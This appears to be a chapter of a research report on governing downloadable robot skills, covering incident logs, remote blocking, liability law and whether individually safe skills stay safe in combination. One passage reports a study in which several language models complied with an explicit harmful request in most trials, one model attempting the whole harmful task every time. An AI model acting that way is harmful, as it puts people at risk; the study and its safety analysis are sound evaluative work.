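Without a log, a family whose guest gets hurt may not know which version was running. The host should record the skill and host versions, each use of a permission, each command the safety filter changed and each stop. It should write the log itself, where no skill can edit it.

The same log shows when the family eats and when the house is empty, so it should stay on the robot, and the host should delete routine entries after a month or so. Totals are enough for the store if the host counts them separately for each version. If the filter suddenly intervenes more often after an update, the store should pause the release. The host can keep the last minute of video in temporary memory and save it only when something goes wrong. Before sending the video, the owner can blur anyone who hasn't consented.

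People without an account should be able to report incidents. A courier or a grandparent, for example, could scan a code on the robot's back and describe what happened. The report should go to the store, the maker and the developer at the same time, because each will be tempted to blame the others, and if only the developer received the complaints, it could ignore or conceal them.

### The power to switch off a skill

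A store that learns of a dangerous skill can stop offering it, warn owners, move robots to an earlier version or block the skill on every robot. If the fault is in the robot's hardware, the maker has to recall the machine itself.

The main argument for remote blocking is speed, because many owners don't read warnings and those who are away can't act on them. Phone app stores can already block apps remotely, and in 2011 Google used this power to remove malicious apps from Android phones. The case is stronger for robots because guests are at risk too.

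There are also arguments against letting a store switch off skills remotely. The family paid for the robot and perhaps for the skill. Companies have used similar powers for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller didn't hold the rights. A government could demand that the store disable a skill it dislikes, and someone who hacks the store could stop every robot at once. Switching off a skill can also harm a disabled owner who depends on it to bring meals.

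The store should be able to block a skill that endangers people or security, but never the whole robot. It should tell the owner why, offer the last safe version if there is one, and publish every block. Two people should have to approve each block, and the developer should be able to appeal. Owners should be able to overrule a block if the skill puts only themselves or their belongings at risk, but not if it endangers someone else, such as a courier.

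An order to block a skill should take control away from the skill without cutting power to the robot. What the host does next depends on the task:

| At the moment of the order | What the host does |
|---|---|
| "Clear the table" is carrying a plate | Takes over the arm and sets the plate on the nearest clear surface |
| "Take in deliveries" has the front door open | Puts the parcel down inside, checks that the doorway is clear and locks the door |
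| "Look in while away" is streaming | Cuts the video at once and tells the owner, who may be watching over a sick parent |
| A skill is helping someone out of a chair | Keeps supporting the person and lowers them back into the seat |

If a skill is recalled for a minor problem, the host can let the current run finish. If the skill may be malicious, the host has to switch to its backup controller immediately. A robot that is offline won't receive the recall order, so for skills that unlock doors, the store could issue approvals that expire after a few days unless the robot renews them.

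### The law in December 2026

No EU law deals specifically with robot skills. Several general ones apply, and most are only now taking effect.

| EU law | What it adds | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Makers report flaws that attackers are using and severe security incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Injured people can claim for defective software without proving negligence | Products sold for the first time after 9 December 2026 |
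| Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements for machines, including protection against tampering | From 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Secure design, handling of flaws, security updates | From 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

**Reporting.** Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available or, for a severe incident, a month after the 72-hour notification. Makers report once, through a single platform that passes the information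 to national response teams, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. In September, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform is running.

The reporting duty covers robots already in people's homes. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's summary, adds that it continues after the maker stops supporting the product. If criminals exploited one of the published flaws in Unitree's G1, the company would have to warn the authorities within a day of finding out. A flaw that nobody exploits doesn't trigger the duty. Neither does a skill that burns a guest through an ordinary fault, because the Act is about attacks and security. Such injuries fall under product safety law.

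Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that most of the other duties begin in December 2027. One is to have a policy for receiving reports of flaws from outsiders, so Hypershell's refusal to handle them would be hard to defend for products it launches in the EU after that date.

Downloaded skills count as products in their own right under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance covers apps that users install but not software that they only access remotely. However, the Act's definitions, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), include a maker's own remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A developer therefore can't avoid the Act by moving an essential part of a skill to a server. The Act probably doesn't apply to hobbyists who give skills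 away.

The maker has to verify compliance again after what the recitals call a substantial modification, meaning an update that may affect compliance or changes the product's intended purpose. An update that adds knife carrying to a dance skill would clearly qualify, while one that only improves the robot's grip probably wouldn't.

Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who changes a machine in a way its maker hadn't planned, and so creates a danger that needs new protective measures, takes on the maker's duties. Private owners who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. A robot maker that runs a skill store will find it hard to shift its duties to others under this rule, since it would have to argue that it hadn't planned for skills.

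The date when the AI Act's high-risk rules apply depends on how the law classifies a system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the postponement of these rules took effect in July. The later of the new dates is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, so it would apply to a household robot if the robot counted as high-risk.

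The United States appears to have no federal safety law written for household robots. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, companies have 24 hours to report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the regulator can order a recall. The act clearly covers the robot, but it is less certain whether it covers a skill sold separately. Injury claims fall under state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

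In China, the Civil Code lets an injured person claim from either the producer or the seller of a defective product, and requires both to warn customers or recall the product if they discover the defect after sale. Since 2021, companies have also had to report security flaws in network products to the industry ministry within two days. This duty is broader than the EU's because it applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. China's new humanoid standards cover the machines and don't settle who pays when a downloaded skill causes an injury.

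### What makers' terms say

Makers' contracts can shift the risk to users. UBTECH's *Walker Tienkung Product Acceptable Use Policy* covers a research humanoid, not a household one, but few makers have published terms that deal so directly with added software. The policy defines "secondary development" as changing or extending the robot's functions, including by training models. Users should register it with UBTECH beforehand, and the company may restrict the robot if they don't. The user alone bears all risks and must compensate UBTECH for its losses, including damage to its reputation. UBTECH can also suspend the right to use the robot, which goes much further than blocking one dangerous skill.

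Some of this is reasonable for a laboratory that writes its own control software, but it would be unreasonable for a family that installed a skill from the maker's own store. It also wouldn't bind the guest, who signed nothing. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, but UBTECH could still try to recover the compensation from a business customer.

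### If an updated skill injures a guest

Suppose the family lives in an EU country that has put the directive into national law, and buys its robot new in 2027. Version 1.2 of the "clear the table" skill arrives with a retrained gripping policy. At the next dinner, the robot squeezes a wine glass until it shatters, and a shard cuts a guest's hand badly enough to need surgery.

The guest can claim compensation from the developer, which counts as the manufacturer of the software if the skill is a commercial product. The guest has to show that the skill was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The developer can't defend itself by arguing that version 1.0 was safe, because it controlled the update.

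The robot maker may be liable too. Its defence is weak if it ran the store and approved version 1.2, since the directive holds makers responsible for software they authorise. Under the preamble, merely making it technically possible to add outside software doesn't amount to consent, so a maker whose robot accepts skills from an independent store has a better defence. It loses that defence if the host should have stopped the squeeze. The manifest specified "grip: light", and a host that didn't enforce that limit is itself defective. Where several companies are liable, the guest can claim the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide it. If the maker is outside the EU, the guest can claim against the importer.

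An **independent store** can be liable if it presents the skill as its own, or if it can't name a responsible company within a month of being asked. That gives stores a financial reason to verify developers. The directive doesn't apply to a hobbyist who gives a skill away, so the guest may have only the maker or the store to pursue.

The family isn't liable under the directive. They could still be liable under national negligence law, for example if they had switched off the safety filter. Their share of the blame wouldn't reduce what the guest can claim from the companies.

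The claim then depends on evidence, most of which the companies hold. A court can order them to disclose it and can presume that the product was defective if they refuse. The host's log would show that version 1.2 was running, how much force it requested and whether the filter reacted. A claimant normally has three years to sue, but routine entries may be gone after a month, so the host should preserve the record of any injury for years.

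If the robot was bought in 2026, the guest's claim would probably fall under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, which don't clearly cover software. The date of the update might change that if a court decided that version 1.2 was a new product, but no court has yet had to decide this.

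## Whether skills that are safe alone are safe together

Reviewers examine one skill at a time, but the family's robot has three. Even if a store has screened and tested each one and found nothing wrong, the family still needs to know whether the robot is safe with all three installed.

Safety here is judged against a specific rule, such as "the arms never move faster than 0.25 m/s" or "nobody outside the home can open the front door". A skill passes if a robot with only that skill installed always keeps the rule, and a set of skills passes if a robot with the whole set installed always keeps it. A rule is compositional if every set of skills that pass individually also passes as a set. The speed limit is compositional if the host checks every command, but the front-door rule is not compositional.

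### Permissions that are harmless apart

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest possible example of capabilities that are safe alone but unsafe together. The paper describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for what those capabilities make possible. The rule $\{u_1, u_2\} \to f$ means that a system with both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can also do $f$. Together, the capabilities and rules form a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points at once. The closure $\text{cl}(A)$ is everything a system can reach from a starting set $A$ by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

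On the family's robot, $u_1$ could be "someone outside the home can send the robot commands", $u_2$ "the robot can unlock the front door", and $f$ "someone outside the home can unlock the front door". Then

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

A skill with only one of these capabilities passes, and $f$ appears only when the robot has both. Spera shows that this cannot happen if every arrow starts from a single capability, because one of the parts can then already reach anything the combined set can reach. A reviewer who checks what each permission could lead to on its own will therefore never find this kind of problem.

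Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper adds some evidence that tasks commonly require capabilities in combination. In 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for software agents, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often such combinations are dangerous.

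In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) state a theorem about skills for software agents: if a combination of two skills is safe, each skill is safe alone, but two safe skills can form an unsafe combination. They count the ordered sequences that an agent can build from a skill's capabilities. A skill with three capabilities allows 15 sequences and one with two allows 4. If the skills share no capabilities, the pair allows 325, and 306 of those are impossible with either skill alone. Most of those 306 will be harmless, but a reviewer who examines the skills separately checks none of them.

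Because the theory assumes that skills only add abilities, the theorem implies that uninstalling one never makes a safe robot unsafe. This may not hold in a household, where removing a skill that checks that the front door is locked at night could leave the family worse off.

Spera's model also gives a store a practical way to check sets of permissions. Every unsafe set contains a minimal unsafe set, which becomes safe if any single permission is removed, so a store can list the minimal sets once and compare each robot's permissions with the list. Spera presents a proof that recognising a minimal unsafe set is computationally intractable, but the proof appears to be mistaken. A program can test the set, then test it again with each permission removed in turn, so a set of five permissions needs only six quick tests. The method is difficult mainly because the full list can be very long.

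### Private information

Computer scientists ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to build military systems that kept secrets from users with low clearance. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which means that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users can observe. If a robot had this property, its network traffic would look the same to a stranger regardless of what happened in the bedroom.

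*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two systems that each have noninterference can produce a system that lacks it. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough found the same failure in a related property, nondeducibility on inputs.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be 1 if someone is at home and 0 if not. A scrambling program receives $x$ and another private bit $y$, tosses a coin to get a random bit $r$, and publishes

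$$p = x \oplus y \oplus r$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The program also sends $r$ over a private channel. Since $r$ is a coin toss, $p$ is 1 half the time whether or not anyone is at home, so the program leaks nothing. Another program copies whatever arrives on the private channel into $y$. It publishes nothing, so it can't leak anything either. With both running, $y = r$ and

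$$p = x \oplus r \oplus r = x$$

The published bit now reveals whether anyone is at home, although the only new connection runs between two private channels.

Feedback causes the problem, because a private output returns as an input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and they found a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that a family of related properties generally holds when systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the next, but not when the output comes back.

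A designer can also choose a property that a combined system has whenever all its parts have it. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one such property, called restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information.

These results are hard to apply to a household robot. The skill "Look in while away" sends private pictures out of the house, so a strict ban on information leaving the home would rule it out, and a ban with exceptions doesn't give the same guarantee. Loops are also hard to avoid, because one skill can save a file or move a cup that another skill then detects.

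### The case for one central check

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *AEROS*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. AEROS is a design for robot software in which a single program makes all the decisions and skills arrive in installable modules. A separate layer, which does the job of the host, checks every action before the robot carries it out. Qin and colleagues claim that this central enforcement makes safety compositional. They give the reason in one sentence, but the full argument would go like this:

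1. Every action goes through the host, whichever skill requests it.
2. The host tests each action $a_t$ against a rule $\Phi(s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the robot's present state $s_t$ and that action, and blocks the action if the rule is false.
3. Every action the robot carries out therefore satisfies $\Phi$.
4. Nothing in this reasoning depends on how many skills are installed or who wrote them, so the rule holds for any set.

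The argument is valid, and older theory supports it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Several such monitors can enforce all their rules at once, and adding restrictions never causes a violation. A speed limit enforced by a safety filter therefore holds with 300 skills or one, as long as the filter checks the robot's combined movement. For example, if one skill drives the wheels forward at 0.3 m/s while another extends the arm forward at 0.3 m/s, the hand moves at 0.6 m/s.

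**Some harms depend on earlier actions.** Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. Reading and sending are each harmless, so a host that checks only the present action can't enforce the rule. It also has to record whether a file has been read. That record becomes part of the state $s_t$, and the argument applies again. The host needs one record for the whole robot, because with a separate record for each skill, one skill could read the file and another could send the message without either breaking the rule. The rule would also block harmless messages. Once any skill had opened a family document, "look in while away" could send nothing until the host cleared the record.

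Information leaks are a harder case. Suppose the family is away on Monday and two robots each switch on the hallway lamp at 7 p.m.

| | When the family is home | When the family is away |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | lamp on at 7 p.m. | lamp on at 7 p.m. |
| Robot B | lamp stays off | lamp on at 7 p.m. |

A monitor would record the same events on both robots that Monday, but a passer-by could infer that the house is empty only from robot B's lamp. Whether something leaks depends on what the robot would have done in other circumstances, and a record of one evening doesn't contain that. Schneider concludes that a monitor of this kind can't enforce a ban on leaks exactly, only a stricter rule, such as requiring the lamp to come on at seven every evening.

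A central check also can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. If the "take in deliveries" skill must eventually lock the door, it never breaks the rule at any particular moment, because it could still lock the door later. A 60-second deadline fixes this, as long as the host locks the door itself when the skill misses the deadline.

Qin and colleagues tested their enforcement on a simulated robot arm with two modules, 12 skills and six rules. In each of 100 trials, they made 18 kinds of request, some of them invalid, such as a skill requesting a blocked knife or running under another module's permissions. The system blocked every invalid request and allowed every valid one. They note that this follows by construction, since the system only applies fixed rules, so the test shows that the code applies those rules correctly. They did not report a trial in which two modules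 could together cause a harm that neither could cause alone. In another experiment, the robot loaded a table-cleaning module while running, and its registry accepted any module in the right format without checking it against the one already registered.

AEROS and Spera's result are compatible because Spera's closure contains what the skills could make possible, while the AEROS rules limit what the robot actually does. For example, combining remote access with a door lock does no harm if the host can identify where an unlock request came from and block requests from outside the home. The rule fails if one skill can pass a request to another and the host no longer has a record of its origin.

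### How many pairs are risky

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often the problem arises in a real registry, in four steps:

1. They downloaded 1,520 software-agent skills from ClawHub. A pattern-matching program gave each skill up to eight labels, such as reading files, sending data over the network or using credentials.
2. They listed ten forbidden combinations of two or three labels. The one that turned up most often joins reading files with sending data, because together these could leak a user's documents.
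3. They set aside 869 skills whose own labels already included a forbidden combination. The other 651 passed.
4. They paired those 651 skills in every possible way, which gave 211,575 pairs, and merged the labels of each pair. A forbidden combination appeared in 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.

Many of these warnings are false, so the team audited 200 of them, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each warning, and a person made the final decision and confirmed 39 as real risks. Because some combinations are much more common than others, the team weighted the results by frequency and estimated that 18.2% of all warnings are real (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The combination of reading files and sending data accounts for 43% of all warnings, but only two of its 20 audited warnings were real.

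The 18.2% is a share of warnings, not of pairs, and one pair can trigger several warnings. The 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 warnings, of which about 14,400 would be real at that rate. The share of risky pairs depends on how those real warnings are spread across the pairs.

| Assumption | Share of all pairs that are risky |
|---|---|
| Each risky pair has exactly one real warning | 6.78% |
| 18.2% of the pairs with warnings are risky | 4.05%, about 8,600 pairs |
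| Real warnings come in threes | 2.3% |

Wang and colleagues estimate the figure at 4.05%, with an upper limit of 6.78%. They say the true figure could be below 4.05% because some of the forbidden combinations contain others, so one risky pair can easily produce three real warnings.

The labels are also unreliable. The team compared them with a language model's labels on a sample of 50 skills, and agreement averaged 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was highest for the network label, at 0.50, but only 0.03 for the file-reading label, and the most common forbidden combination depends on both. Some errors came from plain text, where a phrase like "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a skill used credentials. Another weakness is that the audit's only auditor saw the models' verdicts before deciding and upheld all 159 on which the models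 agreed.

The researchers then tested whether a risky pair of skills makes a language model more likely to do harm. They gave six models the same harmful request three times each and changed only the installed skills.

| Installed skills | Times the models complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 |
| The other skill from the risky pair | 11 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
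| The risky pair | 11 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the combination did not cause it. The explicit request and the model's tendency to comply mattered far more. In a related test, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole harmful task in all nine trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 usually attempted only the first part. Newer models may behave differently. Robots that use a language model to choose their skills would probably vary in the same way, but a skill written as an ordinary program runs without a model's approval.

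The study therefore shows that risky combinations of capabilities are common, but not that they often lead to harm. It also assumes that all the skills run in one shared session without isolation, which a robot with a good sandbox can avoid.

### The Android precedent

Researchers have studied cooperating phone apps for over a decade. Android isolates apps but lets them send one another messages, so an app that lacks a permission can sometimes use another app that has it. This is often intentional, as when an app uses the phone's camera app to take a photo. It becomes a leak when an app with access to private data passes that data to any app that requests it.

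Wang and colleagues credit the 2015 system COVERT with introducing the analysis of permission leaks between Android apps. MR-Droid, published in 2017, scaled up the study of risky communication between apps to 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs of apps.

Android is easier to analyse than a collection of agent skills because its operating system carries messages between apps according to what their manifests declare, whereas a language model can use the result of any skill in another. A robot maker can do the same as Android by allowing skills to communicate only through the host, on channels listed in their manifests. The host could then rule out direct messages between "clear the table" and "look in while away", since their manifests would list no shared channel.

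### Checking a whole set at once

Testing every combination of skills quickly becomes impossible. A set of $n$ skills contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples.

| Skills | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 200, about the size of Reachy Mini's catalogue | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

If a store tested each of the 190 pairs 1,000 times at ten minutes a run, ten robots working around the clock would need 132 days. The family might install a twenty-first skill in that time, which would add 20 more pairs to test.

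Comparing permissions takes almost no time. A forbidden combination is a set of permissions that no skill, and no installed set of skills, may hold together. If $P(s)$ is the set of permissions that skill $s$ holds, the host computes the union

$$U = P(s_1) \cup P(s_2) \cup \dots \cup P(s_n)$$

and flags every forbidden combination $F$ with $F \subseteq U$. With 50 forbidden combinations on the list, the host makes 50 comparisons however many skills there are. Three skills that are risky only together also trigger a flag, because the union includes all three. Wang and colleagues built a check like this for software agents. It takes less than a millisecond per installation and returns "allow", "warn" or "block", depending on how serious the combination is.

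Someone still has to write the list of unsafe permission combinations. If the store has 30 permissions, reviewing all 435 pairs at five minutes each would take about 36 hours, and the store wouldn't have to repeat the work when a new skill arrives. The 4,060 triples would take about 340 hours, though reviewers could skip any that contain a pair already on the list.

As a family installs more skills, the union of their permissions grows until it contains nearly every permission and matches most of the list. Wang and colleagues' check avoids repeating old warnings by reporting only combinations that the new skill completes. But once an owner has accepted one remote-access skill alongside a skill that opens the door, the check would allow a second remote-access skill without a warning. Their tool also has a mode that lists each risky pair separately, and a robot should use both modes.

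The other weakness is that the result depends on the manifests. If a manifest omits a permission and the host doesn't enforce the manifest, the union is too small. If the permissions are too coarse, the check flags harmless sets. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured, a household with 20 skills would get about 42 flagged pairs, about eight of them real risks by their estimate. These numbers are only a rough guide, because families don't choose skills at random, whether for software agents or robots. Still, an owner who had to read 42 warnings would probably ignore the eight real risks.

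### The flag on the family's robot

Suppose the store's list includes "remote access + unlock the front door". Remote access means any connection through which someone outside the home can reach the robot. The family installs its skills in this order:

| Skill installed | What it adds to the union | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | camera, host navigation, arms, tableware | allow |
| Look in while away | remote access | allow |
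| Take in deliveries | unlock the front door | flag |

Installing the skills in a different order would raise the same flag on a different skill. The flag means only that the robot now has both a video connection and control of the lock. It doesn't show that a route exists between them, and the host shouldn't try to find one. The message to the owner should name the possible harm: "One of these skills can be reached from outside your home, and the other can open your front door. Together they could let a stranger in."

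The store and the family can respond in several ways.

| Response | What happens | What the family gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The host refuses to install "take in deliveries" | The skill, even if the flag is a false alarm |
| Warn | The owner decides | Some safety, since many people accept warnings without reading them |
| Narrow the permission | "Look in while away" can send video out, but the only commands it accepts are start and stop | Steering the camera from the phone |
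| Separate the skills | The host never runs them at the same time and lets them share no files or messages | Watching the courier arrive |
| Add a host rule | The door opens only for a delivery that the family approved beforehand | Parcels that nobody expected |

The host rule, combined with the narrower permission, is probably the best choice. The rule depends only on the robot's present state and the requested action, so it keeps working when the family installs a fourth skill. The family may be at work when it approves a delivery, so the approval has to travel over a remote connection. The host should use its own protected connection for this, not either skill's.

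The check should run on the robot, because a store that ran it would need a list of the skills in every household, including skills from other stores. The host can download the list of forbidden combinations and repeat the check whenever the family installs a skill, an update adds a permission or the store adds a combination. A new entry could cover two skills that a family has used together for a year. Unless someone is already exploiting the combination, the host should warn the family and offer a narrower permission before it disables anything.

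## Combinations that meet in the physical world

Suppose "take in deliveries" leaves a parcel on the hallway floor. Later, "clear the table" carries a stack of plates down the same hallway, which its developer never tested with anything on the floor. Both skills keep to their manifests, and the check for forbidden combinations finds nothing because walking and carrying are harmless permissions. The skills exchange no messages and are connected only by the parcel.

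Skills can affect each other through objects, rooms and the robot's own posture. A manifest can grant permission to carry parcels without specifying where they will end up. Even a host that checks every action, as AEROS does, would stop a skill from leaving a parcel in a hallway only if someone had thought to write a rule against it.

### What smart homes show

Smart-home researchers call this kind of connection a physical channel. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes a typical case in which one app switches on a heater after 6 p.m. and another opens a window when the temperature rises above 85°F (29°C). The apps share no device or message, but the heater can warm the room enough for the second app to open the window.

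Wenbo Ding and Hongxin Hu describe the detector IoTMon in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (2018). It searches app descriptions for channels such as temperature, humidity, light and motion, then links each app that changes a channel to the apps that respond to it. Three more detectors followed. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), Wang, Datta and colleagues describe iRuler, which analyses the "if this, then that" rules that people share on the website IFTTT. For *IOTSAFE* (2021), Ding, Hu and Cheng switched real devices on and off to see which ones affected each other. In *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021), Ozmen, Celik and colleagues describe IoTSeer, which combines the apps' code with physical models that they adjusted to one house.

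| Detector | Sample | What it found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoTMon | 185 official SmartThings apps | 162 hidden chains, 37 of them highly risky | Works from descriptions, so it can't tell which room a device is in |
| iRuler | 315,393 shared IFTTT rules | At least one conflict in 66% of simulated households | Linked 22.3% of unconnected actions and triggers, and missed 9.2% of connected ones |
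| IoTSafe | A three-room home | 39 real interactions | 91 of the 130 interactions predicted from code did not occur |
| IoTSeer | A house with 14 controllable devices, 6 sensors and 39 apps | 16 violations of safety rules, all confirmed in the house | Earlier tools found 2 of the 16 and raised 18 false alarms |

The 66% figure is weak evidence about physical channels. IFTTT keeps each household's rules private, so the researchers constructed plausible sets from each rule's install count. The most common conflict was a duplicated action, which is often harmless. Only 3.2% of the rules could trigger another rule through the physical environment, compared with 64.8% through a shared device or service.

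The IoTSafe test is more useful for robot stores because it measured how many predicted interactions were real. Seven in ten were not, often for simple reasons such as a heater and a thermometer being in different rooms. A store that warned families about every possible interaction it inferred from two skills' descriptions would probably give many false warnings too. Ding and colleagues also built a monitor that predicts risky conditions. Its predictions were nearly 96% accurate, and it prevented 53 highly risky conditions under 36 household rules. Prediction matters because a heater keeps warming a room after it is switched off, so a rule that waits until the room reaches the temperature limit acts too late.

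Both teams used a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. A motion sensor can't tell the vacuum from a person, so a home that unlocks the patio door when it detects movement inside may unlock it for the vacuum while the family is out. Ozmen and colleagues write that "each app is individually safe" in this case. A humanoid would trigger motion sensors in the same way in every room it enters.

Newer work has made conflicts easier to predict. *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024) used a language-processing network on 60 apps, matched 56 of them to the right channels and found 99 possible conflicts. Whether a conflict occurs still depends on the home, since opening a window changes the temperature in some houses and hardly at all in others. The latest study, *From Ideal to Real* (2026), tested ten smart-home rules by using language models to imitate residents,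 because the random inputs of ordinary testing don't resemble human behaviour. The models it used, Vicuna and Llama 2, are now old. Robot testers could use the same method to make simulated families less predictable.

The measuring approach doesn't transfer as easily to robots. IoTSeer needed about 30 minutes of data for each controllable device, or seven hours for the whole house. That works for a heater, which stays in one place and affects a few physical channels, but a robot with hands can move nearly any object to nearly any place.

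### When one skill follows another

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, gave an exact condition for running one controller after another. Each controller $\Phi$ has a goal $G(\Phi)$, the set of states in which it finishes, and a domain $D(\Phi)$, the set of states from which it reliably reaches its goal. Controller 1 prepares controller 2 if

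$$G(\Phi_1) \subset D(\Phi_2)$$

In words, the second must work from every state in which the first can end. For a downloaded skill, $G$ must also include the states the skill leaves behind when it fails or someone stops it halfway.

Suppose one skill puts a cup on the counter, up to 3 cm from the intended spot. A skill from another developer then picks up the cup and puts it in the dishwasher, but it was tested only with cups up to 2 cm out of place. Each skill could pass its own review, even though the first can normally leave a cup 2.5 cm out of place, which is farther than the second was tested for.

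If the cup is equally likely to land anywhere within the 3 cm circle, the share outside the tested range is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 56\%$$

Real cups would probably land closer to the centre. But even if only 10% landed outside the tested range, a family that moves one cup twice a day would have 73 such placements a year. The second skill may well handle these, but nobody has tested it on them.

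The first developer could make the placement accurate to within 2 cm, or the second could test its skill with placement errors of up to 3 cm. The host could also measure the cup's position and nudge it into place. If the host's camera can be off by 0.5 cm, the host should start the second skill only when the cup appears to be within 1.5 cm of its target.

The cup's position is easy to declare, but the cup may also be full, wet or turned with its handle to the wall. A developer who tested only empty cups may not think to declare these conditions.

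Burridge and colleagues chained controllers so that each one's goal lay inside the next one's domain. They tested this on a robot arm that used a flat paddle to bat a ball over a beam and then bring it to rest. They also showed that the whole chain is safe if no controller in it ever drives the ball into an obstacle when the ball starts inside that controller's domain.

In theory, the robot should have succeeded every time, but it succeeded in 49 of 60 runs (82%). It lost five balls over the beam and six while switching from catching the ball to balancing it. The researchers had estimated the controllers' domains from simulations and experiments, and the cameras sometimes misjudged where the ball was. The researchers then added backup controllers, which no proof covered, to rescue stray balls, and restricted the catching controller to fewer starting states. With these changes, the robot succeeded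 in 57 of 60 runs (95%). When the throws were deliberately wild, it succeeded in only 23 of 60, mostly because it couldn't reach the ball in time.

Start and end conditions in a skill's manifest will also be estimates, usually made by people with less data. A host that relies on them needs a recovery routine for failed handovers.

### Guarding a sequence with behaviour trees

Many robots use a behaviour tree to decide which skill runs. The ROS 2 navigation software and Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot both use them, according to *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021). The host goes through the tree from the top many times a second. In a part of the tree called a sequence, it checks the first branch each time and moves on to the second only while the first reports success, so the first branch can interrupt the second at any moment.

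Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren used this feature to prove a safety result in their book *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017). Let $O$ be a set of states the robot must avoid, such as an empty battery. The first branch is safeguarding with margin $d$ if it keeps the robot out of $O$, finishes within a bounded time, and can still do both from any state within $d$ of those where it reports success. The second branch can then be anything at all, as long as

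$$\max_x \lVert x - f_2(x) \rVert < d$$

where $f_2(x)$ is the state one step after $x$ when the second branch is in control. A step shorter than $d$ can't jump over the zone in which the guard still works.

In the book's example, the guard sends the robot to its charger when the battery falls to 20%. The robot stays within 100 units of the charger, and a trip of that length uses 10 percentage points of charge. Each step of the second branch uses less than 5 points. The guard therefore takes over with more than 15% left, and the robot reaches the charger with more than 5%.

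This suits a skill store because the host's maker can write the guard without knowing what the second branch will contain. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018) uses the same result to put a neural network in the second branch.

But the guarantee covers only the danger its guard was built for. A second guard further along does not run while the first is running, so a robot heading to its charger may ignore a rule about hot soup. The method also works only for dangers that approach gradually, such as a battery running down over hours. A glass at the edge of a table can go from safe to broken in one step. The method also assumes that the guard always finishes its job, although the book calls a similar assumption about all of a robot's actions "fairly strong" and gives unreliable grasping as the example.

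Safety alone also doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes a task such as washing the dishes. For that, each branch has to end in a state from which the next can start, as in the cup example. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) extends that condition to a wider class of trees.

### Joining learned skills

Even the developer of a learned policy may not know which starting states it works from. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a robot that picked up a soda can correctly but ended with its arm raised and turned away from the bin. A skill for throwing the can away may fail from that position even though the pickup succeeded. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) attributes part of the problem to developers testing each skill from a starting state saved from a demonstration. In a real job, the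 robot has already driven somewhere, opened doors and changed its view before the skill starts.

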